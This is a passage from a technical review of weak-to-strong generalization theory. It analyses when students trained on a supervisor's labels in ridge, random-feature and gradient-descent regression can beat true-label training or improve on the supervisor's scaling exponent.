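The mask therefore multiplies the true-label error by 0.638 and the best supervisor multiplies it by 0.616. K is proportional to n in all three cases, so n cancels from the ratios. At 10,000 samples the errors are 0.042, 0.027 and 0.026. At a million samples each is a tenth of that, as an exponent of 0.5 requires. (The supervisors' own errors at 10,000 samples are 0.020 for the mask and 0.018 for the best supervisor, both lower than their students'.)

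For any r below 1, the same integrals give the best supervisor's factor as

(α − 1)^r × cos(πr) / (α (1 − 2r))

with the limit √(α − 1) × π/(2α) at r = 1/2. For r above 1 the factor is (α − 1)/α. The mask's factor tends to 1 there, because it keeps the leading directions as they are and drops only directions that hardly matter. The last column below translates the best supervisor's gain into extra data: the true-label student would need this multiple of its sample size to reach the same error.

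| α | r | Exponent | Factor, best supervisor | Factor, best mask | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.2 times |
| 1.2 | 1/2 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.8 times |

On hard targets, most of the gain comes from removing signal that the student could not learn. The mask does nearly all of this removal, which is why its factor is so close to the best supervisor's in the rows with r = 1/8. On smoother targets, and when the variances decay slowly, the gain comes mainly from amplification, and the mask helps little.

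No single constant limits the gain for all problems. With r = 1/8, the best supervisor's factor is 0.16 at α = 10 and approaches zero as α grows. For any one spectrum and target, though, the factor is fixed. Cui and colleagues estimated α = 1.2 and r = 0.15 for a kernel on MNIST's odd and even digits. With those values, the factor would be about 0.83, so a supervisor with perfect knowledge of the target would reduce the student's noiseless error by only about a sixth.

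### Simulations

Ildiz and colleagues tested the theory with 500 features, variances k^(−2) and signal energy k^(−1.5), the same power laws as in the main example. They trained students on true labels, the best supervisor's labels and the best mask's labels, for a range of sample sizes. The measured errors matched the theoretical curves, and the students trained on the supervisor's and the mask's labels both had lower error than the student trained on true labels.

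With only 500 features, the constants differ from those for infinitely many features. At n = 200, the noise-free formulas give factors of about 0.70 for the best supervisor and 0.75 for the best mask. The best supervisor amplifies roughly the first 126 directions, and the best mask keeps roughly the first 203. The gain shrinks to zero as n approaches 500, because the student can then recover every direction.

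The finite number of features also affects the slopes. On logarithmic axes, the error curves for samples of 50 to 450 were fairly straight at first but bent as n approached 500. When Ildiz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 features and the same sample sizes, the curves were consistent with power laws of equal exponent. Because these sample sizes span less than a factor of ten, the evidence that the exponents are exactly equal comes from the mathematics. The team also counted how many of 500 features satisfied the mask's rule for α = 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The counts agreed well with the predicted linear growth in n, especially for larger α.

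The simulations matter because the paper's accuracy guarantee does not cover the scaling result. Under Theorem 1, the risk formula is close to the student's actual error with high probability if n and p grow in proportion and the variances of all directions stay between fixed positive bounds. With a power-law spectrum, the variances eventually fall below any fixed lower bound as features are added. The theorem also requires the noise variance to stay above a positive bound, so it does not cover noise that shrinks to zero. The guaranteed margin is absolute, and for a margin of 0.01 the theorem guarantees nothing until there are more than 2 billion features, even if its unspecified constant is 1. The unchanged exponent is therefore proved for the formula, but extending it to real students at large n relies on the formula's close agreement with simulations.

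### Supervisors that learn from data

Ildiz and colleagues also derive the student's error when the supervisor is itself fitted by ridgeless regression on a finite sample (Theorem 2). Such a supervisor also shrinks its coefficients, so the share of each true coefficient that the student recovers is, on average, the supervisor's share multiplied by the student's own. The supervisor's random errors enter the student's labels as additional false signal. Measured errors agreed with this formula in simulations with 100 and 1,000 features, several spectra, and equal sample sizes for the two models.

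A trained ridgeless supervisor shrinks the late directions heavily, as the best supervisor does, but it also shrinks the leading directions, which the best supervisor amplifies. Whether it can beat true labels depends on how much data it was trained on. In the main example (α = 2, r = 1/8, no noise), Theorem 2's formula gives a student error about 5% above that of a student trained on true labels if the supervisor learned from as many true labels as the student has inputs, and about 14% below if it learned from four times as many. So a supervisor doesn't have to be built with knowledge of the truth to beat true labels at the same student sample size, at least when the labels are noiseless, but it does need more true labels than the student has inputs. In both cases, the student remains less accurate than its supervisor.

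### The link with covariate shift

Ildiz and colleagues connect their result to covariate shift, in which training and test inputs have different distributions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024), by Mallinar and colleagues, studies this problem for ridgeless regression and distinguishes beneficial shifts from malignant ones.

If a supervisor doubles the true weight in one direction, it gives an input the same label that the true function would give if that feature were twice as large. In Observation 1, Ildiz and colleagues claim that training on a supervisor's labels is therefore equivalent to training on true labels with rescaled inputs. From this they conclude that covariate shift cannot change the exponent either.

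Both versions train the student on the same labels, but the supervised version uses the original inputs and the covariate-shift version uses the rescaled ones. Suppose the scale factor is 2 in every direction and there is no noise. A student trained on the supervisor's labels learns twice the weights it would have learned from true labels. A student trained on doubled inputs and true labels learns the same weights as it would have without the doubling. Their test errors differ, so the proof of the equivalence fails.

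The conclusion about exponents fails as well. Take α = 2, a very smooth target with r = 2, and noiseless true labels. Let the training inputs keep their original variances in the first n/2 directions and have zero variance in the rest. With n examples, the student learns those n/2 coefficients exactly, so its only test error is the energy beyond direction n/2. This error falls with exponent 2αr = 8, compared with 4 without the shift. Changing the inputs removes the shrinkage and the spillover in the leading directions altogether, which changing the supervisor's weights cannot do. The proofs about the best supervisor and the best mask do not use the equivalence, so this mistake does not affect them.

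## Why can better labels not improve the exponent in the student's own sample size?

A linear student's labels affect only how it combines its training inputs. As the student's sample size n_s grows, the squared distance between the target and even the best combination shrinks with exponent 2αR. The ridgeless student of Ildiz and colleagues, whose label noise vanishes as n_s grows, already has this exponent on true labels, so better labels can only improve its constant. If noisy labels or a large penalty give a true-label student a worse exponent, better labels could improve that exponent.

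Neither of the two main papers gives the following argument for this limit, but its steps are short enough to check.

### What the labels can change

Suppose a student starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step adds to the weights a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the student's current error on it. However long the training lasts, the weights have the form

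w = c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + … + c_n x_n

where x_i is the i-th input's list of features. The set of all such combinations is the span of the inputs. Ridge regression also ends up there. Any part of w at right angles to every training input would add to the penalty without changing a single training prediction, so the best w has no such part. The same reasoning covers the ridgeless student, which picks the smallest weights that fit.

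The labels determine only the coefficients c_i. If the features are pixels, for example, the student's weight vector is a linear combination of its training photographs, and the labels determine each photograph's coefficient. This is true whether the labels come from a linear supervisor, a neural network, or a person who knows the target and has seen the student's inputs.

The value of input i along direction k is k^(−α/2) × z_ik, where z_ik has variance 1. Let b_k be the target's signal along that direction, so that b_k² = k^(−(1 + 2αr)). The student's error is then

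excess test error = sum over k of (b_k − k^(−α) × (c_1 z_1k + … + c_n z_nk))²

This is the squared distance between the target and a combination of n random vectors, so it is at least the squared distance from the target to their span. The expression also holds for a student with very many random features. A narrow student is also limited by its width.

### How fast the distance shrinks

Let q_k be the average share of direction k that lies in the span. None of these shares can exceed 1, and they add up to n because the span has n dimensions. If the inputs are Gaussian, reversing the sign of one feature in every input does not change their distribution, so the cross terms between directions average to zero. The average squared distance is therefore the sum of (1 − q_k) × b_k². It would be smallest if the span contained the first n directions completely and nothing else, which gives

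average error ≥ sum over k > n of k^(−(1 + 2αr)) ≈ n^(−2αr) / (2αr)

The exponent therefore cannot exceed 2αr, whatever the labels. For non-Gaussian inputs, the same bound holds on average over random signs of the b_k, though the exponent could be higher for a particular target.

For very smooth targets (r above 1), the limit comes instead from reproducing the first direction alone. To do this, the student has to combine its inputs so that their components along all the other directions cancel. With n inputs, it can cancel the components along only about n directions, so it always misses some of the first direction.

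The missed share of direction 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), with t = z_1ᵀ M^(−1) z_1. Here z_k is the list of the n values z_ik, and M is the sum of k^(−2α) z_k z_kᵀ over k ≥ 2. Keeping only the terms of M for directions n + 1 to 3n can only increase t, so for Gaussian inputs the average of t is at most (3n)^(2α) × n/(n − 1). Because 1/(1 + t) is convex in t, its average is at least 1/(1 + the average of t), which is at least about (3n)^(−2α). The exponent therefore cannot exceed 2α either.

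Together, the two bounds limit the exponent to 2α × min(r, 1), or 2αR, the same exponent as in the theorem of Ildiz and colleagues. This limit also applies to the student models in Wu and colleagues' analysis, because the missed signal in their formulas falls no faster than K_s^(−2αR), where K_s is the number of directions the student fits, and K_s cannot grow faster than n_s.

### How much the best possible labels could help

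The bounds fix the exponent but not the exact constant. A large-sample approximation for the projection onto a random span gives the missed share of direction k as

(k/L)^(2α) / (1 + (k/L)^(2α)), with L = n × 2α sin(π/(2α)) / π

For α = 2, L is about 0.90n. *Precise expressions for random projections* (2020) derives upper and lower bounds for such averages at finite sample sizes. The limit on the exponent does not depend on the approximation.

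A ridgeless student with more features than inputs can fit any labels, so it can reach every point in the span. Someone who knew the target and the student's inputs could therefore choose labels that put the student at exactly the minimum distance from the target. The table compares such tailored labels with the best fixed supervisor, for α = 2 and no noise. The last two columns give the student's error as a fraction of its error on true labels.

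| Target smoothness r | Exponent | Best fixed supervisor | Labels tailored to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With r = 1/8 and 10,000 inputs, the student's error is 0.022 with tailored labels and 0.026 with the best fixed supervisor. The rigorous bound is 0.020, so the approximation can't be far off in this case. In all three rows, tailoring the labels to the inputs reduces the error as much as giving the best fixed supervisor's student 41% more data.

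The negative result of Ildiz and colleagues is stronger because their supervisor knows the target. If the best fixed supervisor cannot improve the exponent, one trained on data cannot either. The span argument also covers supervisors that know which inputs the student will receive.

### If only the true labels are noisy

The theorem assumes that both kinds of label have the same shrinking noise, which keeps the true-label student at the limit of 2αR. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, only the true labels have added noise, and that noise does not shrink.

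The next table uses the running example (α = 2, r = 1/2, noise variance 1 in the true labels), for which 2αR = 2. The supervisor in the second row has a well-chosen penalty and learned from as many noisy true labels as the student has inputs.

| Student | Labels | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | Noisy true labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ridgeless | Trained supervisor's predictions | 0.012 | 0.00013 | 2/3 |
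| Best ridge penalty | Noisy true labels | 0.012 | 0.00013 | 2/3 |
| Ridgeless | Exact target values | 0.0000025 | 2.5 × 10^(−12) | 2 |

Weak supervision changes the exponent between the first two rows. The ridgeless student stops improving when trained on noisy true labels, but a student that copies the supervisor almost exactly keeps improving because the supervisor's penalty has already removed most of the noise. This exponent is better than baseline A's, and the theorem does not rule it out because the theorem assumes shrinking noise.

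In the third row, penalising the true-label student removes the advantage. The supervisor helped only by supplying regularisation that the student lacked and could have had directly. According to Wu and colleagues, no choice of widths, penalties and student sample size gives a student a better exponent in the number of true labels than a well-tuned supervisor has. When there are as many true labels as student inputs, the well-tuned true-label student has the same exponent as that supervisor.

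A penalty on the true-label student does not match the exact target values in the last row, though. A supervisor can approach those values if it learns from many more true labels than the student has inputs. Suppose both models are very wide, the supervisor is well tuned, and it learns from n^c true labels, with c at least 1. The formulas of Wu and colleagues then give the ridgeless student an exponent in n equal to the smaller of

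2αR and c × 2αR / (1 + 2αR)

In the example, c = 1.5 gives an exponent of 1, which is better than the 2/3 of a tuned student trained on true labels. Reaching the limit of 2 requires c = 3, so a student with 1,000 inputs would need a supervisor trained on about a billion true labels. The exponent does improve when one counts only the student's inputs, but the improvement comes from the supervisor's extra true labels.

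### If the student has a ridge penalty

In their appendix on ridge regression, Ildiz and colleagues do not extend the scaling law. By the span argument, the limit of 2αR applies to ridge students, but the claim that the best supervisor leaves the exponent unchanged does not.

For a power-law spectrum, the share of direction k's energy that remains as error with the best supervisor simplifies to

ω (k/K)^(2α) / (1 + ω (k/K)^(2α))

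The student then misses signal as if it fitted about K × ω^(−1/(2α)) directions instead of K. For a ridgeless student, ω tends to the constant α − 1, so the supervisor multiplies the number of directions by a constant. If the student's penalty is large enough that K grows more slowly than n, ω is of order K/n and tends to zero, so this factor grows like (n/K)^(1/(2α)).

In the running example, suppose the labels of both students have fixed noise of variance 1. The best true-label student uses a penalty of order n^(1/3) and has exponent 2/3. A student with the best supervisor can use a larger penalty, of order n^0.6, so it fits only about n^0.2 directions' worth of noise. The supervisor inflates the signal enough to offset the extra shrinkage, so the student learns the signal in about n^0.4 directions. Both parts of its error then fall with exponent 0.8. At a million inputs, its error is about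 0.00002, compared with 0.00013 for the best true-label student.

So an all-knowing supervisor can improve the exponent of a ridge student relative to baseline A, even when the true-label student uses the best penalty for its own labels. This is consistent with the span argument, because the improved exponent of 0.8 is still well below the limit of 2. It also supports the view of Wu and colleagues that regularisation matters. But a supervisor that learned only from n noisy true labels could not produce this gain for a whole class of such targets, because the minimax limit (baseline C) has exponent 2/3 here.

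### How rigorous the no-change theorem is

Ildiz and colleagues prove the unchanged exponent only for their risk formula, because their accuracy guarantee does not cover infinitely many features with vanishing variance. For Gaussian inputs, the span argument proves that no labels can make the student's actual average error fall faster than n^(−2αR). The claim that the ridgeless true-label student reaches this exponent still depends on the formula. If that student's error falls more slowly than the formula predicts, better labels might improve the exponent. The close match in the simulations makes this unlikely, at least over the range of sample sizes they cover.

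For r below 1, the proof mistakenly omits a square on one constant, which affects the size of the lower bound but not its exponent. The theorem also leaves out the boundary case r = 1. In that case, the formulas for true labels and for tailored labels both give an error proportional to n^(−2α) × log n, so better labels do not change the rate there either.

### Students that escape the limit

The limit holds only if the span is fixed before the student sees any labels. One way to change the span is to penalise some directions more than others. If the labels are noiseless, a student with no penalty on the first n/2 directions and an infinite penalty on the rest has exponent 2αr instead of 2αR. This is the same improvement as in the covariate-shift example.

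This helps only when r is above 1. For harder targets, the student still cannot capture more than n directions' worth of signal, however it weights the directions. To do better, it would need a penalty that favours combinations of directions that resemble the target, which requires knowing the target.

A student that learns new features can acquire such knowledge from its labels. The argument doesn't apply to this student, because the labels influence the span of its features as well as the coefficients. In the extreme case, one feature becomes the target function, and a single noiseless example is then enough to find the right weight.

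Starting from pretrained weights is a less powerful change. If the starting weights are fixed, the student only has to learn the difference between them and the target. The same limit applies to that difference, so the exponent improves only if the difference is smoother than the target.

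## When does a student's error fall faster than its supervisor's?

In very wide models, a student improves on its supervisor's scaling exponent when the supervisor fits too many feature directions for its amount of data and the student fits suitably fewer. The extra directions contain mostly noise, which the student's ridge penalty filters out. Wu and colleagues derive the exact conditions and find that the student can reach the best ridge exponent, 2αR/(1 + 2αR), even when its supervisor's error does not fall at all.

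Both models are random-feature ridge regressions, and each draws its own random features from the same distribution. When both are very wide, this difference in features hardly matters, so the models differ only in their sample sizes and penalties.

### Two filters in sequence

Ridge regression filters the signal in its labels, shrinking the late directions most. Let t_k be the share of the k-th true coefficient that the supervisor recovers on average, and s_k the share that the student recovers of the k-th coefficient in its own labels. Because the supervisor produces those labels, the student recovers s_k × t_k of the true coefficient on average.

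The deterministic equivalent of Defilippis and colleagues gives the error of one ridge regression. Wu and colleagues extend it to two in sequence. For very wide models, their formula for the student's error simplifies to the sum of two parts:

signal part = sum over k of e_k × [(1 − s_k t_k)² + ω_s (1 − s_k)² t_k²]

noise part = (τ_t² + E_t) × (1/n_t) × sum over k of t_k² × [s_k² + ω_s (1 − s_k)²]

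Here e_k is the signal energy in direction k, τ_t² is the noise variance in the true labels, and E_t is the supervisor's excess test error. As before, ω_s is Ω_s/(1 − Ω_s), where Ω_s is the sum of the student's s_k² divided by n_s.

The signal part is the risk formula of Ildiz and colleagues with the supervisor's multiplier g_k set to t_k. Their analysis allows any multipliers, but a trained ridge supervisor's multipliers are always below 1.

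The noise part comes from the supervisor's training, which leaves a random error with variance t_k² × (τ_t² + E_t)/n_t in the supervisor's k-th coefficient. The student keeps a share s_k of that error. The rest behaves like label noise, and a fraction of it ends up in the student's other coefficients. If s_k = 1 in every direction, the student copies the supervisor perfectly and the two parts add up to E_t.

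The running example (α = 2, r = 1/2, noise variance 1) shows why a second filter can help. Suppose the supervisor has 1,000 true labels and fits K_t = 63 directions. In direction 3, the signal energy is 0.037 and the supervisor's noise is about 0.001, so a student should keep what the supervisor has learned. In direction 30, the signal energy is only 0.000037, while the noise before shrinkage is still about 0.001, or 28 times as strong. The supervisor passes 82% of the coefficient there, including both signal and noise. A student with K_s = 10 keeps a tenth of what the supervisor passes in that direction, which removes much more noise than signal.

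The signal and the noise are equally strong where k^(−3) = 1/n_t, which is at direction k = n_t^(1/3), so a well-tuned ridge regression fits about n_t^(1/3) directions in this example. The student should also fit about that many, whether its supervisor fits 63 directions or 600.

### Students that fit at least as many directions

We express K_t and K_s as powers of the number of true labels, K_t = n_t^(z_t) and K_s = n_t^(z_s). If K_s grows at least as fast as K_t, the student's filter passes nearly everything the supervisor's filter passed. By Corollary 1 of Wu and colleagues, the supervisor's noise then gives the student an error of the same order, and the supervisor's missed signal gives it an error of at least the same order. The student therefore cannot have a better exponent.

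In the example with K_t = 63, a ridgeless student with 1,000 inputs fits 637 directions. It has copied the supervisor, including its noise, and its error is 0.051, compared with 0.052 for the supervisor.

### Students that fit fewer directions

If K_s grows more slowly than K_t, the noise part is of order

τ_t² × (K_s/n_t) × (1 + K_t/n_s)

The first term, K_s/n_t, is noise in the directions that the student fits. A ridge regression that fitted K_s directions and was trained directly on the n_t true labels would have the same amount of noise.

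The second term comes from the directions that the supervisor fits and the student does not. The supervisor's total noise is of order K_t/n_t, and most of it lies in these directions, where it acts as noise in the student's labels. A ridge regression with n_s examples passes about K_s/n_s of its label noise into its predictions, so the second term is of order K_s K_t/(n_s n_t). This is no larger than the first term, up to a constant, if the student has at least K_t examples.

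The signal part is of order K_s^(−2αR), since the student's filter is now the stricter one.

These orders are enough to derive Corollary 2 for very wide models. The corollary concerns supervisors whose error is mainly variance, meaning that z_t is above its best value of 1/(1 + 2αR). Such a supervisor has exponent 1 − z_t. Let n_s = n_t^b. The student's exponent is better exactly when

(1 − z_t)/(2αR) < z_s < the smaller of z_t and b

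The lower limit ensures that the student's missed signal falls faster than the supervisor's error, and the upper limit ensures that the noise does too. If the student has enough inputs, the lower limit is below the upper one, so a suitable student exists for every supervisor whose penalty is too small.

The next table applies the formula to the running example with n_s = n_t = n. The student's penalty is about n^(1/3) in every row, which gives K_s = n^(1/3).

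| Supervisor | Supervisor's error, n = 1,000 | Student's error, n = 1,000 | Supervisor's error, n = 1,000,000 | Student's error, n = 1,000,000 | Supervisor's exponent | Student's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned, z_t = 1/3 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.00013 | 0.00017 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Penalty too small, z_t = 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.0031 | 0.00013 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| No penalty, z_t = 1 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 1.0 | 0.00028 | 0 | 2/3 |

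The student of the well-tuned supervisor does slightly worse than the supervisor, because the second filter removes some useful signal. The student's scaling exponent is no better than the supervisor's, as is the case for every optimally tuned supervisor.

In the last row, the supervisor is barely better than a model that always predicts zero, yet at a million true labels its student's error is about 3,500 times smaller than the supervisor's. This happens because the supervisor's noise is spread over a very large number of directions. With n = 1,000, each early coefficient has a noise variance of about 0.002, so the first ten together add only about 0.02 to the supervisor's error. The supervisor has learned the important directions well, but its estimate also includes hundreds of useless ones.

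The student's penalty does not have to be exactly right. The following exponents are for the same target, again with n_s = n_t = n.

| z_s | Student's penalty λ_s | Student's exponent, supervisor with z_t = 0.6 | Student's exponent, supervisor with z_t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | n^0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | n^(1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | n^(−0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
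| 0.8 | n^(−0.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1/n or less | 0.4 | 0 |

When z_t = 0.6, the supervisor's exponent is 0.4, and the student's is higher for any z_s between 0.2 and 0.6. When z_t = 1, the student's exponent is higher than the supervisor's for any z_s between 0 and 1. Even a student whose penalty stays fixed as the data grow has an exponent of 0.5, which is higher than either supervisor's. But a student that fits too few directions can do worse than its supervisor. With z_t = 0.6 and z_s = 0.1, the student's exponent is half its supervisor's because the student discards signal that the supervisor had learned.

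### How many inputs the student needs

To get the full benefit, the student needs about K_t inputs, which can be far fewer than the number of true labels. With a million true labels and z_t = 0.6, K_t is about 4,000. A student whose sample grows in proportion to K_t can reach exponent 2/3 if its penalty keeps K_s at n_t^(1/3). The penalty must be chosen for the student's own sample size, because K_s depends on n_s/λ_s.

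With still fewer inputs, the leaked noise dominates and the best exponent falls. By the formulas of Wu and colleagues, when b is below z_t it is

2αR × (1 + b − z_t) / (1 + 2αR)

For z_t = 0.6 and b = 0.4, this is 0.53. The advantage over the supervisor disappears at b = 0.2.

A very large number of inputs helps the student only a little. With a million true labels, the error of the unpenalized supervisor's student falls from 0.00028 with a million inputs to 0.00021 with infinitely many. The remaining noise comes from the true labels and is the same in every prediction the supervisor makes, so more predictions cannot average it away.

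The student also needs a penalty that limits it to fewer directions than its sample size would allow. A small sample can't replace this penalty. A ridgeless student with n_s inputs fits only about n_s directions, but a fixed share of its label noise remains in its predictions. Suppose there are a million true labels, z_t = 0.6, and the student has 251 inputs (b = 0.4). A ridgeless student has an error of 0.0029, only slightly below the supervisor's 0.0031. With a well-chosen penalty, the student's error is about 0.0008.

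Wu and colleagues contradict themselves about students with very small penalties. In their discussion of very wide models, they say that these students improve the exponent over a range of sample sizes. But under Corollary 2, the exponent improves only if z_s is strictly below b, which excludes these students, and the student scaling law in Theorem 4 agrees with the corollary. The second half of Corollary 1, which states that the student's noise falls faster whenever z_s is below z_t, also needs the condition that z_s is strictly below b.

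So a very wide ridgeless student never improves on its supervisor's exponent, however many inputs it has. This means the student in Ildiz and colleagues' theorem would not have improved on the exponent of a trained ridge supervisor either.

### What the theorem guarantees

The exponents above are those of the deterministic equivalent. To apply them to real students, Wu and colleagues need to bound the difference between this formula and the student's actual error. They do so in Theorem 2, but their bound is weaker than the one for a single ridge regression.

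The formula's margin is additive, whereas for a single regression it is a fraction of the error. With high probability, the margin is of order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, for a broad range of spectra and penalties, where n is the smallest of the two sample sizes and the two widths. This can be much larger than the student's error. In the running example with a million labels, the formula predicts an error of 0.00013, but the margin would be 0.001 even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1.

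Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the asymmetric terms that arise when two different models act in sequence. The problem appears in the signal part, where (1 − s_k t_k)² expands to 1 − 2 s_k t_k + s_k² t_k². In the leading directions, s_k and t_k are both close to 1, so these terms nearly cancel. If the theory determines each term only to within a small fraction of its size, the uncertainty can exceed their sum.

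Even with an additive margin of order n^(−1/2), a student with a predicted exponent of 2/3 must have an actual exponent of at least 1/2. This is enough to show that its error falls faster than that of a supervisor with exponent 0.4 or 0, but not that its exponent is exactly 2/3.

The theorem can establish the exact exponent only when the student's error falls more slowly than the margin. For the best student, this requires 2αR to be below 1. With α = 2, the target smoothness r must be below 1/4, so only hard targets qualify. Wu and colleagues point out that when α is close to 1 and r is close to 0, the theorem covers cases in which the supervisor's error does not fall and the student's error falls at the minimax rate. They conjecture that a proportional bound holds for a broad class of spectra and targets, and leave the proof to future work.

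Theorem 2 also requires a positive penalty for both models, though the penalty can shrink like any fixed power of the sample size. The theorem therefore narrowly excludes the supervisor in the last row of the first table. It does cover a supervisor with λ_t = 1/n_t, whose error also levels off.

### Simulations

Much of the evidence for cases the theorem does not cover comes from simulations. Wu and colleagues simulated a Gaussian linear model with 20,000 feature directions, power-law spectra, and power-law targets. They trained supervisors on increasing numbers of true labels, trained several students on each supervisor's predictions, and averaged the results over 25 independent runs.

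In one experiment, the supervisor had a penalty so small that its error was mainly variance. The supervisor's error stayed level as the number of true labels grew, while the error of a properly tuned student fell at the minimax rate. In another, the supervisor was tuned optimally. Its error fell at the minimax rate, and no student's error fell faster. In both experiments, the measured errors closely matched the deterministic equivalent and the predicted slopes.

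The Gaussian features in these simulations satisfy the theory's concentration assumption, so Wu and colleagues also tested the formula on non-linear features, which may not. They used a synthetic target that depends on a single direction of the input, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The supervisor and student had equal widths and sample sizes, but the supervisor's penalty was half the student's. Over ten runs, the formula again tracked the student's error as the widths changed. This is good evidence that the formula applies to realistic features. It is weaker evidence about the exponents, because the experiments varied the width at a few fixed sample sizes and did not measure how the error falls as the amount of data grows.

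### Is the student only repairing a bad supervisor?

In very wide models, the student improves the exponent only if the supervisor is under-regularised. Anyone who still had the n_t true labels could therefore retrain the supervisor with a better penalty and get the same exponent, and usually a better constant, without a student. In the example without a supervisor penalty, retraining on 1,000 true labels gives an error of 0.012, compared with 0.027 for the student.

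The objection is correct about the mechanism. Moniri and Hassani (2025) had already proved, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that a student in ridge regression can compensate for a supervisor's under-regularisation. Wu and colleagues add that this compensation can change the exponent. If the supervisor's penalty was too large, however, the supervisor never learned some of the signal, and a very wide student cannot improve the exponent by filtering what is left.

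Whether the objection matters in practice depends on who controls the supervisor. The true labels may be confidential or lost, or the supervisor may be a finished model that can only be queried. Anyone who wants a better model must then train it on the supervisor's predictions, and the theory shows that a penalty on the student can recover most of the accuracy lost in the supervisor's training. Under-regularised supervisors need not be rare. In the running example, a supervisor whose penalty stays fixed as the data grow has exponent 1/2, and a student trained on its predictions can reach 2/3.

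Choosing the student's penalty without true labels is a harder practical problem. The usual method is to pick the penalty with the lowest error on held-out labelled examples. If the supervisor also produced those labels, this method favours students that copy the supervisor. For the supervisor with z_t = 0.6 and 1,000 true labels, the student with K_s = 10 differs from the supervisor by 0.038 in mean squared error, and a ridgeless student differs by less than 0.0001. The method would therefore select the ridgeless student, although its true error is 0.051, compared with 0.013 for the student with K_s = 10.

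There are two ways around this problem. Someone who knows n_t, α and r can calculate a suitable penalty, and rough estimates are good enough for some improvement because a wide range of penalties helps. Otherwise, held-out true labels can be used; by a rough calculation, about 400 would separate the two students in the example by two standard errors. But anyone who has 400 true labels could also train on them, so the case for using the student is strongest when the supervisor learned from far more labels than are still available.

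### Does the student deserve to be called strong?

In the GPT-4 experiments of Burns and colleagues, the strong model was larger than the weak one and had learned more before it saw any weak labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) keep only the difference in size. Their weak supervisor has few random features, and they attribute the student's success to its greater size.

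The very wide student of Wu and colleagues has no such advantage. It has the same kind of features as its supervisor, and width limits neither model. It succeeds because it fits fewer directions, and Wu and colleagues describe the supervisor here as "richer" than the student. If the student instead has unlimited inputs and is limited only by its width, it must be narrower than the supervisor to reduce the supervisor's noise.

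The student is more accurate than its supervisor, as measured by baseline B, but it has less capacity, so "denoising" would be a better name for what it does. This distinction matters when applying the result to large pretrained models. A pretrained student might also need few directions to fit a task, because its features already suit that task. Its labels could then improve for the same mathematical reason, since it could not reproduce much of the supervisor's noise. But that ability would come from better features, whereas in the theory of Wu and colleagues both models have features from the same distribution. The theory shows that a suitable penalty is enough to improve the exponent, but not how much a student with better features could add.

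## Do other training methods and neural networks follow the same rule?

Linear students trained by gradient descent mostly follow the same rule as ridge students, with early stopping in place of the ridge penalty. They can improve on a supervisor's exponent when the supervisor has fitted too many feature directions. On very smooth targets (r above 1), though, early stopping gives a better exponent than any ridge regression. It is still unclear whether neural networks follow the same rule. In several experiments the student was more accurate than its supervisor, but none of those described below measured whether weak supervision changed the exponent.

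### Step size in place of a penalty

Wendao Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study linear supervisors and students trained by stochastic gradient descent. (Diyuan Wu and colleagues, who analysed ridge regression, are a different group.) Training starts with all weights at zero and uses each example once. After each example, it adjusts the weights in proportion to the error and to a step size that starts at γ and halves at regular intervals.

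On average, the share of the k-th coefficient that remains unlearned is about

exp(−T × k^(−α))

where T is the sum of all the step sizes. Up to a logarithm, T is γ times the number of examples n, so the model learns about K = (γn)^(1/α) directions. A ridge regression fits about (n/λ)^(1/α), which means that a small step size acts like a large penalty. Stopping early also reduces T and has the same effect.

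For noisy true labels, Theorem 8 of the paper gives an error of order

(γn)^(−2r) + (γn)^(1/α)/n

ignoring logarithms. These are the familiar bias K^(−2αr) and variance K/n. In the running example (α = 2, r = 1/2), a fixed initial step size gives exponent 1/2, just as a fixed ridge penalty does, and a step size that shrinks like n^(−1/3) gives 2/3. The proof that the variance cannot be smaller treats the step size as if it never decayed, which contradicts the paper's own upper bound. The resulting rate agrees with the one for ridge regression, however, so the slip probably does not affect the exponents.

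Unlike ridge regression, a single pass of training can learn only about n^(1/α) directions, because training becomes unstable if γ exceeds a fixed limit. That is too few for hard targets, where r is below (α − 1)/(2α), and the exponent is then only 2r. Further passes over the same data would increase T and remove the limit on directions. The table compares the best exponents for α = 2 and fixed label noise.

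| Target smoothness r | Best ridge | Best single pass | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

### Early stopping and very smooth targets

Early stopping avoids the saturation of ridge regression. In the earlier example with α = 2 and K = 10, ridge regression missed about 1% of the first coefficient, while gradient descent misses a negligible fraction, exp(−100). A model trained by gradient descent can therefore fit only a few directions, and thus little noise, without underestimating the leading coefficients.

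Several results support this. Li and colleagues point out that kernel gradient descent never saturates, and *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) derives the same result for gradient descent in continuous time. *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves minimax rates without saturation for single-pass stochastic gradient descent with a class of kernels on the sphere. The one exception is very hard targets at very large sample sizes, where the limit on a single pass also gives reason to expect problems.

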